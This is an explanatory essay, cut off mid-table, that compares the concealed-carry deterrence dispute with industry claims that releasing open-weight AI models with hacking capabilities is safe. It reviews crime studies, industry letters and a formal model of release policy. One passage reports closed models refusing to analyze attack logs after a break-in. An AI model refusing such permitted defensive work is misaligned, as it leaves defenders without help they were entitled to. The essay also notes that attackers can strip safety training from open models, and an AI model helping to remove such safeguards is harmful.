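# What the dispute over guns and deterrence teaches about claims that spreading dangerous AI capabilities is safe

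## The claim that wide access makes people safer, for guns and for AI models

Concealed carry is the practice of carrying a hidden handgun in public. American states set their own rules for it, and since 1997 researchers have argued over whether letting more people carry reduces or increases crime. Those who expect less crime rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to suffer for it or fail. In the summer of 2026, some of the largest technology companies argued similarly that if everyone has powerful AI models, the people who defend computer systems will outmatch those who attack them. The gun dispute has nearly thirty years of data, far more than the AI dispute, so it is a good case for studying what kind of evidence can support such a claim.

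### Carry laws and the deterrence argument

Supporters of looser handgun-carry laws argue that robbers weigh the likely takings against the chance of injury or arrest. If more people carried handguns, the chance of injury would rise, some robbers would give up, and crime would fall. Because the guns are hidden, robbers could not tell who was armed, so unarmed people would be protected too. Supporters also argue that a looser law should add guns mainly on the victims' side, because criminals already carry guns illegally while law-abiding people wait for permission. The economists John Lott and David Mustard tested this argument on county crime figures in 1997, and the research dispute dates from their paper. Theory alone cannot show whether they were right, since more carrying could also put more guns into quarrels and into thieves' hands.

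For most of the twentieth century, states that allowed people to carry concealed handguns in public usually let a sheriff or judge decide who could do so, and that official could refuse an applicant without much explanation. Right-to-carry laws removed this discretion and gave most adults a right to carry. The stricter kind, called shall-issue, requires officials to grant a permit to anyone who meets set criteria, which may include a background check and some training. The looser kind, called permitless carry or, by supporters, constitutional carry, lets legal gun owners carry concealed handguns without a permit. Shall-issue laws spread first, from a few states to most of the country; Florida's 1987 law is the best-known early one. In 2022 the US Supreme Court's *Bruen* decision ended official discretion in the handful of states that still had it.

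Permitless carry came later and spread faster. The Trace (2023), a news site that covers guns, counted only four states without a permit requirement in 2013: Vermont, Alaska, Arizona and Wyoming. Alabama, Ohio, Indiana and Georgia brought the total to 25 in 2022, according to *Which States Allow Constitutional Carry?* (2025) by USCCA, an association of people who carry guns. Florida and Nebraska followed in 2023. Louisiana and South Carolina brought the total to 29 in 2024, and no state joined in 2025. About 46.8% of Americans now live in these states, according to Shooting Illustrated's *Carry Permit Numbers Decline with Increase in Constitutional Carry*.

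Most of the 29 states that allow permitless carry had shall-issue laws beforehand, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public*. Studies of the 1990s usually measure what happens when officials lose the discretion to refuse a permit, while studies of the 2010s often measure what happens when a state stops requiring a permit that nearly every applicant would have received. In Ohio, PolitiFact reports, county sheriffs issued 202,920 licenses in 2021 and turned down 2,668 applicants, about 1.3%. Police associations still opposed permitless carry because the permit let officials check for basic requirements such as training in how to handle a gun. The low refusal rate doesn't prove that the check had no effect, since people who expected a refusal may never have applied.

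A carry law also only permits people to carry guns. Deterrence depends on how many guns people actually carry, and no official count of that exists. Permits have long served as a rough stand-in. Lott's Crime Prevention Research Center publishes a yearly tally of permit holders, which gun-rights groups follow closely, as the NRA does in *CPRC's Latest Report Outlines the Robust State of Concealed Carry in America* (2025). Shooting Illustrated reports that permit holders now make up 7.8% of American adults and that their number is falling. That doesn't necessarily mean fewer people carry, because more than half the states no longer require a permit.

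### The same claim for AI models

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut users off. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* recounts how the dispute over open and closed models intensified in July 2026, while the Trump administration was debating how to respond to popular Chinese open-weight models.

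Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the boldest version of the safety claim in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 10, 2026. He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a "cybersecurity superintelligence", an AI far better than human experts at breaking into computer systems and protecting them. That person could break into almost any system. If everyone has one, he argues, every system becomes more secure than it is today, because the same AI that can find a hole can also help the owner close it. He makes the same argument about lawyers and businesses, and he calls the general idea a balance of power.

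The thought experiment goes from one owner to billions, all with equal strength. Zuckerberg later drops the equality. He writes that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, and sometimes better models, and that society has to make sure they always hold the advantage. He proposes that AI companies lend engineers to help the government harden critical infrastructure. He also proposes that they give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training, so that officials can start patching before the public gets the finished model. These conditions make his claim narrower than the one about everybody having superintelligence, because wide access is now safe only if defenders start earlier and have more resources. He is most confident about a future in which AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure. For the years before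 that, he relies on this plan and on his expectation that defenders will have more computing power.

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg calls for "additional humility" about biological and chemical weapons because there are few precedents. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done much damage with them, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He doesn't suggest that giving the public wide access to AI would offset this threat. He wants AI companies to keep reducing these risks in their models, governments to control the physical production of dangerous materials, and regulators to approve new treatments faster. He would adjust his approach if harmful cases began to appear, which is sensible when each case does limited harm but a poor rule when one case could be a pandemic.

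Zuckerberg's essay is only partly a defense of open weights. He defends open models and says that Meta will soon resume releasing some, but his main plan is a free or cheap service that Meta would run for billions of people. In principle, a company can monitor how people use such a service, which it cannot do with downloaded weights. But Zuckerberg also promises a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see what users do, which would remove much of that difference.

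Seventeen days earlier, 25 companies and organizations had signed an open letter, published as NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its security argument is more modest. The signatories argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to threats. Open models let many teams look for vulnerabilities at once, as programmers have long done with open-source software. Closed models can be breached by intruders and can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories also concede that the risks of open weights are "real and distinct", that the developer has no control over the weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

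The letter perhaps moves too quickly from there to its conclusion. Even if defenders need strong models, that need supports giving them to everyone, rather than to defenders alone, only if defenders cannot get them otherwise or attackers already have them. The first condition held for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. After a break-in in July 2026, its staff turned to open models because closed ones refused to analyze the attack logs. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues for the second condition in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He points out that open models trail closed ones by only a few months and that attackers can strip out the models' safety training. He adds that defenders outnumber attackers, own more of the computing hardware, and control the software under attack, so they can vet it with AI before release.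 Saxe's point about open models is somewhat circular as a defense of further releases, since attackers have those models because developers released them.

The letter quickly gained support. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the same text with a longer list of names, had more than 270 signatories by August 3, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did not sign. Axios noted that a company's business model can help predict where it stands. NVIDIA sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them, while Anthropic makes money by selling access to closed models. But OpenAI also sells closed models, and it signed. A company's commercial motive is a reason to check its argument, but not a reason to think the argument is false.

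### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter three days later, according to the timeline in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). He denies that his company has ever wanted to ban open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

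Amodei disagrees with them about security. He rejects the idea that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers" and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up the development of Covid vaccines. He thinks open weights make the problem worse because developers can hardly put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with the results used to judge whether open models pose a greater risk.

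Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the NVIDIA letter sound more certain than it is when he uses the word "necessarily." Its signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Both sides accept that wide access could make people safer or less safe, but they disagree about what to do before anyone knows which. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Amodei wants proof before release, which puts the burden on the developer. Pre-release tests can answer only part of his question, because they can show what a model can do but not how many defenders will adopt it or how fast they will patch.

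The blogger Scott Alexander found the reply ambiguous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he noted that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so an approval limited to harmless models might soon apply to very few. Less than a year later, in September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a new Chinese open-weight model significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though it could also benefit defenders. By then, Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

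### Guns as an argument about AI

People on both sides of the dispute over wide release have compared it to the gun debate, and each side thinks the comparison helps its case. David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), uses it against wide release in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (2026), published in the institute's online magazine, The Strategist. He begins with the American saying that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. In the full text, which also ran in Open Forum as *Balance of terror*, he asks readers to imagine handing very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. He says Zuckerberg is proposing roughly this. Cold War strategists struggled to find a stable arrangement between two nuclear powers, and Wroe sees no reason to expect one among billions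 of players. Even if one emerged, he says, the world might first have to live through a period of "carnage".

Wroe also finds it telling that Zuckerberg "exempted" biological threats from the balance of power. That word is a little unfair, because Zuckerberg still expects faster science to be the long-run answer to biological risk. But he also relies on controls over materials and on AI companies reducing the danger in their own models. He never explains why wide access should protect people from hackers when protecting them from biological threats takes so many extra measures.

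Gun-rights writers have used the comparison to argue for wide access to AI. The newsletter Open Source Defense's *OSD 384* describes the Second Amendment as resting on the idea that people should decentralize dangerous technology, and that the good this does will solve the bad. Its writers want the same rule for making, selling, buying and owning AI, which they grant is dangerous. As evidence that this will turn out well, they cite the internet, which grew with little regulation, disrupted a great deal, and by their estimate left consumers better off by tens of trillions of dollars or more.

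Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It criticizes a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI development. It argues that such rules might hold for a while, since a giant data center is about as hard to hide as a large illegal gun factory, but that the work will move into people's basements as computing gets cheaper, much as 3D printers have put gun-making beyond the reach of rules for big manufacturers. The article argues that bans fail, not that people are safer when everyone has the technology, and it supports several limits, including a prohibition on letting AI control dams and power plants. People often make these two arguments together, in the gun debate as well, but testing the first requires evidence on whether a ban reduces access, while testing the second requires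 evidence on what happens to victims when access grows.

### What evidence on harm cannot settle

Much of the case for wide access rests on principle rather than on rates of crime or computer break-ins. The Trace reports that supporters of permitless carry argue that, under the Second Amendment, Americans should not need the government's permission to carry a gun. A study that finds a few percent more assaults gives someone who believes this no reason to change their mind, and a study that finds fewer would not persuade someone who thinks armed strangers have no place in a supermarket.

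The AI documents mix their claims in the same way. Much of the July letter is about prices, competition, and the fear that customers will be locked into one supplier. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, defends open models as a tool for activists under authoritarian governments. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, makes the liberty case by arguing that people who own their AI could be free yeomen, while people who rent it from a few companies could end up as serfs. Some of these claims are factual, and economists could study whether open models lower prices, but such a study would not measure harm from misuse.

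In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg presents concentrated power as a matter of safety. He argues that the most dangerous outcome would be for leading labs to build powerful models and keep them for themselves. That would be a harm, possibly a very large one, but it is different from theft or sabotage by people with downloaded models, and a count of break-ins would not include it. Wroe answers that nobody has to choose between the two dangers, since elected governments can regulate access without seizing it. He may be right, but how much risk of misuse to accept to keep power dispersed is still a judgment about values. Better data on misuse would only help people estimate how much harm they would be accepting.

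Someone can doubt the safety claim and still oppose restrictions, as Alexander does. He says he would be shocked if the "good guy with an AI" side turned out to be right, but he would still let them try, because he expects the first serious misuse to be small and the government to react hard after it. He admits that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that this small warning might never come. The letter's signatories themselves conceded another gap, which is that a government reacting after the fact can only stop future releases, because it cannot recall a model that is already out.

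### Counterfactuals, confounders, identification and marginal risk

Open Forum's text of the Wroe article appeals to "gun death statistics" against the deterrence argument, and Open Source Defense appeals to the wealth that the internet created. Neither appeal works as it stands, because each describes only what happened, not what would have happened otherwise.

They lack a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same place or people without the change under study. Suppose a state drops its permit requirement and murders fall by 5% the next year. If they would have fallen by 10% anyway, there were more murders under the new law than there would have been without it, even though the count went down. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so researchers studying carry laws always have to try to build a believable substitute for it, usually from data on other states.

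Substitutes mislead when there is a confounder, something that affects both who gets the change and the outcome, because its influence can be mistaken for an effect of the change. For example, a survey might find that companies that use an AI model to check their code suffer fewer break-ins than companies that don't. The model may be the reason. But security budgets could be a confounder, if companies with big budgets bought the model first and would have had fewer break-ins with or without it.

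Researchers use "identification" to mean the assumptions and data that let them infer a causal effect from observations. If a state drew lots to decide which counties could drop the permit requirement, the two groups of counties would otherwise differ only by chance, and a simple comparison would be enough to estimate the effect. States don't assign laws at random, so an analyst might instead compare Ohio, which dropped its permit requirement in 2022, with Pennsylvania, which kept one. The comparison identifies the law's effect only on the assumption that crime in the two states would have followed the same trend without the change. More data from the two states can make the estimate more precise, but it can't correct the error if that assumption is wrong. Much of the gun dispute has been about assumptions like this one.

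In the AI debate, the marginal risk of a release is its counterfactual harm, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. An open-weight model that explains a software flaw already described in a public database adds close to nothing, but one that writes a working attack that only a few dozen specialists could previously have written may add a lot. Saxe is making a marginal-risk argument when he says that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organization it likes by traditional means. The argument is strong for that team, but we can conclude little from it about the far larger number of people who lack the team's skills.

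The answer also depends on which existing tools the analyst counts. Almost any new release adds only a little to what attackers could already do with the open model released three months earlier. A series of such releases can still greatly increase what attackers can do, even if no single release looks dangerous. An analyst who compares the latest model with a world without open models will report a much larger increase than one who compares it with the previous release, though the two may agree on all the facts.

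## What theory predicts about spreading weapons and AI capabilities

Economists on both sides of the dispute over right-to-carry laws accept that theory cannot settle it. Lott and Mustard (1996), in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*, the working-paper version of the article that began the dispute, called the net effect of shall-issue laws ambiguous before testing it. Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017), in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*, agreed that theory leaves the effect ambiguous, though they drew the opposite conclusion from the crime data. Theory is still useful because it identifies the channels through which a law could act and the quantities that would determine which channels dominate.

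### How more carrying could lower crime

Spreading guns could reduce crime mainly through deterrence. The economist David Friedman, whom Donohue and colleagues quote, used invented numbers to show how much risk hidden guns could create for robbers. Suppose one elderly woman in ten carries a gun, and one in ten of those manages to kill a mugger who attacks her. Then one mugging in a hundred ends with a dead mugger, and few purses hold enough money to justify that risk. Donohue and colleagues reply that instead of quitting, muggers can hit the victim over the head first or get ready to shoot if she reaches into her bag. This may raise the victim's risk much more than the mugger's.

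An armed victim or bystander may also interrupt an attack that has already begun, but this seems to be rare. Donohue and colleagues cite a five-year study of violent crimes in which 99.2% of victims did not use or threaten to use a gun. Such infrequent use limits how much interruption can achieve at present levels of carrying. But the figure is weak evidence against deterrence, because a survey of victims doesn't count robberies that were deterred before they began.

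Lott and Mustard base their case for deterrence partly on what criminals report. In a survey of prisoners in ten states, 56% agreed that criminals would not attack someone they knew to be armed. But robbers don't know who has a concealed gun, so the answer applies better to open carrying. Even then, a robber who avoids a visibly armed person may rob someone else.

### How more carrying could raise crime

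Carrying a gun can turn a quarrel into a shooting. In September 2013, two Michigan drivers with carry permits pulled over to fight about tailgating and shot each other dead. Lott and Mustard answer such stories with permit records. Florida issued 221,443 licenses between October 1987 and April 1994, and the state recorded only 18 firearm crimes by license holders in that time. Donohue and colleagues think permit records understate the problem, since police don't catch every offender and states don't revoke the permits of offenders who have died. They also argue that much of the added crime would come from people without permits.

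Theft is one way that could happen. In a 2015 survey, people who carried guns outside the home had guns stolen at a rate of a little over 1% a year. At that rate, 16 million permit holders would lose about 160,000 guns a year. Donohue and colleagues lower the figure to about 100,000 to exclude thefts from homes, which carrying does not cause. The estimate is rough, but even a much smaller number would mean that a law meant to arm potential victims also supplies criminals with guns. *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?* (Donohue, Cai and colleagues, 2022) estimates that gun theft in large cities rose by 50% after these laws.

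Criminals may also arm themselves in response. In one study that Donohue and colleagues cite, two-thirds of prisoners serving time for gun offenses said that the possibility of an armed victim had mattered at least somewhat when they decided to use a gun. This complicates the case for both sides, because fear of armed victims may lead some robbers to quit and others to bring a gun. But many robbers would bring one anyway. *Motivation To Go Armed* (Wright and Rossi 1986) asked 1,982 inmates about their reasons, and those who had used guns in crimes ranked intimidating the victim first.

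When more people carry guns, the police can also be strained. Officers have to process permits, investigate accidental shots and stolen guns, and approach every stopped car more warily. Donohue and colleagues cite an estimate that a police force 10% larger has 3% to 10% less crime. If work related to legal carrying took up 2% of a force's time, the same estimate would imply 0.6% to 2% more crime. They also suggest that carry laws encourage people to answer insults with violence, but the evidence for this is thinner. It includes an experiment in which Southern men reacted more aggressively than Northern men to being bumped and insulted, a regional difference that is little evidence about the effect of permits.

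All of these effects could also be small. VerBruggen (2022), in *More Guns, Same Amount of Crime?*, points out that people who carry guns legally may be unlikely to commit crimes or to suffer them. Much American violence is among young criminals who could not get a permit, so a carry law may have little effect on it.

### Hidden protection and the LoJack study

Lott and Mustard claim that concealed guns protect people who don't carry them, and something like this has happened with cars. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it is there, so it doesn't lead thieves to choose a different car. If thefts fall after LoJack arrives in a city, every car owner benefits.

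Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt measured that benefit in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), using LoJack's gradual spread from Massachusetts in 1986 to a dozen American markets by the end of 1994. They found that car theft fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of each state, while other crimes changed little. According to NBER's summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), every three units installed in a central city prevented about one theft a year. The police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall, and made arrests three times as often. Buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so too few people bought the device.

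This benefit to strangers depended on thieves not knowing which cars had LoJack. In Mexico, Ford installed LoJack in certain new models in certain states and advertised which ones. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) found that theft of the protected cars fell by about 55%, but most of those thefts moved to other people's unprotected cars in neighboring states, especially the same models sold there without the device.

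LoJack therefore supports one step of the case for concealed carry, that hidden protection can deter crimes against people who lack it. It doesn't support the whole case, because LoJack can't raise crime in any of the ways that guns could. Nobody can use a transmitter to steal a car or threaten someone during an argument. LoJack also worked by helping the police catch thieves, whereas widespread carrying may make police work harder.

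In Mexico, coverage among the protected models fell from 100% to about 40% as the cars aged and some owners stopped paying for the service, yet the drop in theft stayed roughly the same. Gonzalez-Navarro infers that deterrence may reach its maximum at low coverage, perhaps close to the 1.5% to 2% in the American study. If guns work in a similar way, the first carriers would provide most of the deterrence, while later ones would add little but still bring more guns into quarrels and parked cars.

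### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A city has 5,000 violent crimes a year, and a new law leads 50,000 more people to carry guns. Fear of armed victims prevents 4% of the crimes, or 200. Every 1,000 new carriers lead to 3 additional crimes through quarrels, thefts and the other channels, or 150 in total. Violent crime therefore falls by 50, or 1%.

Now suppose that deterrence prevents 3% of the crimes and every 1,000 carriers lead to 4 additional ones. The law prevents 150 crimes and adds 200, so violent crime rises by 1%. Changing the first rate by one percentage point and the second by one crime per 1,000 carriers reversed the law's effect. No survey of robbers or permit holders comes close to measuring either rate that precisely.

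The answer can also change as more people carry guns, even if both rates stay the same. If 100,000 people carried in the first case instead of 50,000, and deterrence had already reached its maximum, it would still prevent 200 crimes, but the additional crimes would double to 300. The law, which reduced crime when fewer people carried, would now increase it. Two researchers who studied the law at different times could therefore correctly reach opposite results.

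### Commey's model of open-weight release

The benefits and harms of open-weight AI models also depend on who gains access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes mathematically the choice between releasing and withholding a model. The analysis starts with a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defense, and considers three groups outside the laboratory. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds its model. Opportunistic adversaries mostly misuse whatever is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers and organizations that could use the model for protection.

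The laboratory can choose among four policies:

- **Controlled access:** people use the model only through a service that the laboratory controls.
- **A defender-first window:** selected defenders receive the model at once, and the public gets the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, with default protections such as refusing harmful requests.
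- **Minimally restricted open weights:** it publishes them immediately with few protections.

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the default protections but that many opportunistic ones won't bother.

Withholding a model delays people only until they find an adequate substitute. They might steal the weights, copy the model's behavior through its outputs, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release. Commey gives each group a constant acquisition rate, which is its chance of finding a substitute per unit of time. The average wait is one divided by this rate. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and wait about 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years.

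Proposition 1 compares how much time each group has with the capability under restriction. Commey counts later years for less, using a discount rate r of 0.35. For a group with acquisition rate a, the discounted time with access is

a / (r × (a + r)).

Immediate release would give every group 1 / r, so under restriction a group gets the fraction a / (a + r) of what release would give it. At the baseline values, that is about 73% for sophisticated adversaries and 67% for defenders. Restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever their rate is higher than defenders', because it delays defenders more. This is a real weakness in the case for withholding, but it doesn't show that release is better, because the calculation leaves out opportunistic misuse and counts only how long each group has access, not what the group does with it.

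One of Commey's own cases shows how much that omission matters. In it, sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at a rate of 0.5. After a year of restriction, the chance of still lacking a substitute is exp(−2), or about 14%, for adversaries and exp(−0.5), or about 61%, for defenders. If the capability is five times as useful for attack as for defense, release adds 5 × 0.135, or about 0.68, to what adversaries can do and about 0.61 to what defenders can do. Without that factor of five, release would seem to help mainly defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who would hardly ever find a substitute, also gain nearly the full capability.

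Proposition 3 asks when the overall balance turns in favor of release. In a simplified version of the model, the advantage of open release over controlled access is

D + (H / r) × a / (a + r),

where a is now the sophisticated adversaries' rate, H is the yearly harm they do with the capability, and D is release's advantage if they could never find a substitute. D is usually negative in the cases people worry about. As a rises, the second term grows and makes up some of the deficit, but it can never exceed H / r. If the deficit is larger than that, controlled access is better however fast adversaries find substitutes. Otherwise there is exactly one threshold. Write θ for the deficit as a fraction of H / r. Open release is better once a exceeds

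r × θ / (1 − θ).

If r is 0.35 and θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute within about 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.9, the threshold rises to 3.15, and adversaries would have to find a substitute within about four months on average for release to be better.

Faster substitution strengthens the case for release by making restriction less useful. Harm under restriction rises to the level of harm under release, which stays the same. Saxe's argument that attackers already have comparable models has this form. Zuckerberg's claim that systems would become more secure than they are today needs further support, because release can be the best remaining option even as the world gets more dangerous.

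Proposition 5 concerns the defender-first window. Giving defenders a model early protects nobody until they have used it to fix something, so the window works only if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If selected defenders deploy their protection at rate m and the window lasts w years, the chance of success is

m / (m + a) × (1 − exp(−(m + a) × w)).

If the window is one year, defenders need two years on average (m = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (a = 4), then the first factor is 0.5 / 4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 1 − exp(−4.5), or 0.989. The chance of success is about 0.11. Even an unlimited window would raise it only to one in nine, because adversaries would usually finish first. With Commey's baseline rates, where selected defenders need about five months and adversaries about a year, the same one-year window succeeds about 70%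 of the time. A company that tells defenders how many months of head start they will get has therefore given only the length of the window, and the chance of success also depends on how quickly defenders and adversaries work.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey then compares all four policies in a fuller version of the model, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. The baseline inputs and formulas give the following results, in arbitrary units of welfare. The last column covers a wider set of 2,048 input combinations.

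| Policy | Discounted harm | One-time loss from irreversible release | Other benefits | Net welfare | Best policy in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 1.69 | 0 | 0.23 | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | 1.44 | 0.21 | 0.75 | −1.07 (after a delay cost of 0.17) | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | 1.70 | 0.38 | 0.97 | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 2.58 | 0.52 | 1.14 | −1.96 | 6.8% |

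The "other benefits", such as privacy, competition and local control, explain why safeguarded open weights beat controlled access at the baseline. The two policies are almost equal on harm alone, and controlled access is ahead once the loss from irreversible release is included. The defender-first window is the only open policy that does better than controlled access on harm and irreversibility combined, and only slightly. So someone who cites Commey as showing that open release is often best should add that this ranking counts the other benefits. The baseline doesn't support the narrower claim that immediate release is safer.

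For the wider comparison, Commey varied thirteen inputs, including the acquisition rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and how much defenders gain from working in large numbers. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. The share in which safeguarded open weights were best rose from 26.8% to 60.4% as the gains from many defenders increased. Faster substitution by adversaries cut the share for controlled access from 25.3% to 12.9%, a smaller change than varying the benefits of openness produced.

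Each of these shares, including the 43.6%, is the fraction of a chosen range of inputs in which one policy is best, not the probability that it is best. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data, and the shares change with the range. When he narrowed the ranges, controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations. When he widened them, it was best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. All three ranges contain the same baseline, and an analyst could defend any of them. The model is most useful as a list of what to measure. Commey names six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute and how often access to a model leads to working protection.

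### Where guns and AI models differ

Guns deter mainly through fear. A concealed gun can prevent a robbery without being drawn if the robber worries that it might be there. AI defends mainly by helping people repair software, so a defender who has only found a flaw has not yet protected anyone. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the defender must still build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. In the paper's model, giving both sides the same AI at the same time can leave defenders worse off, and releasing it early to defenders helps them. That result depends on the assumption that the defender's path is longer, which is reasonable for most software. In one example from the paper, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix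 271 flaws before the model's public release.

Repairing software can protect people who have no AI model, much as LoJack protected people who had not bought it. For example, everyone who updates Firefox benefits from Mozilla's work. But attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Landolt and colleagues report that the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. People who update late may be in more danger after the repair than before it, like the Mexican owners of unprotected Fords. Since a few maintainers can fix widely used software for everyone, wide access to AI models matters most for systems that only their owners know, such as a hospital's own network.

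Attackers are also harder to identify online. A mugger has to stand in front of the victim, who may shoot him or describe him to the police. An online attacker can work from another country through other people's computers, and the victim has no safe way to strike back. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no provider can log the activity or close the account. Fear of punishment therefore prevents fewer attacks, and defenders have to rely more on making attacks fail. AI could help trace attackers, which would make it more like LoJack than a gun.

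One software attack can reach many victims because everyone who runs the same program has the same flaw, whereas a gunman can harm only people within range. This is why carry studies can count crimes and average them, while a few enormous incidents might dominate the harm from AI. Defense has the same reach, because one patch can protect millions of computers. Breaking in is usually only the first of several steps, and defenders may catch the intruder at any of them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) is therefore somewhat too pessimistic when it repeats security researchers' common claim that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must guard everything.

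Copying a model costs almost nothing, and unlike a stolen handgun, a copied model can equip any number of people while its original owner keeps it. Copies also cross borders easily. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that no single country can contain models by restricting them, and points to DeepSeek R1, a capable reasoning model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite American limits on chip exports. Running a copy can still be expensive. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for its Kimi K3 model, which rules out most casual criminals and most small defenders.

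Finally, nobody can recall published weights, whereas a legislature that allowed permitless carry can require permits again, although it cannot easily retrieve guns bought in the meantime. How much this difference matters depends on whether defenders can catch up. An old model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as people fix those flaws, but one that helps with a biological weapon may stay dangerous for much longer. In Commey's baseline, the one-time loss for safeguarded open weights is 0.38. Raising it to about 0.73, which is within his widest range, would eliminate their advantage over controlled access.

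## State-by-state crime regressions from 1997 to the 2000s

To find out whether deterrence outweighs the added harm, Lott and Mustard collected FBI crime figures for 3,054 American counties from 1977 to 1992. Earlier researchers had mostly compared average crime rates between places, or before and after a law, without controlling for income, arrests or most other factors. Ten states adopted shall-issue laws during those years, and Lott and Mustard compared counties in those states with the rest of the country. For the next decade both sides used this method, often on the same data, and reached opposite results.

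Lott and Mustard preferred county data to state data because a new law changed more in some counties than in others. Police officials told them that populous counties had been the strictest about permits, while many rural ones already issued them to most applicants. Only ten of the more than 850,000 people in Fairfax County, Virginia, had a permit in 1995, when the state was about to loosen its rules.

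### The difference-in-differences equation

Their method is a form of difference-in-differences, which means comparing the change over time in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. For each type of crime, the main equation has this form:

ln(Cᵢₜ) = aᵢ + yₜ + b × Lᵢₜ + g × Xᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

- Cᵢₜ is the crime rate in county i in year t. The equation uses its natural logarithm, ln, so that effects come out as proportional changes.
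- aᵢ is the county effect, a fixed number for each county. It absorbs whatever stays the same there, such as being a big city.
- yₜ is the year effect, which absorbs any rise or fall that hits all counties in the same proportion.
- Lᵢₜ is 1 if a shall-issue law is in force, 0 if not, and a fraction in the year the law begins.
- b is the estimated effect of the law. If b is −0.08, crime is about 7.7% lower, because exp(−0.08) is 0.923.
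- Xᵢₜ stands for the control variables, and g for the weights the equation gives them.
- eᵢₜ is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

With two places, two periods and no control variables, b is simply the adopter's change in log crime minus the other place's change.

The control variables include the arrest rate for each crime, population, population density, income per person, and unemployment, welfare and retirement payments. Lott and Mustard also split each county's population by race, sex and age, using three racial groups and six age groups, which gave them 36 more variables. They wanted to remove as many confounders as they could, but no set of control variables can guarantee that crime in the two groups of counties would otherwise have followed the same path.

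### The 1,570 murders

Lott and Mustard found that after states passed shall-issue laws, violent crime fell and property crime rose. They then applied each estimate to the crimes recorded in 1992 in counties without such a law. They estimated that the law would have prevented 8.5% of the 18,469 murders in those counties, or 1,570 deaths.

| Crime | Estimated change | Change in 1992 if the remaining states had adopted |
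|---|---|---|
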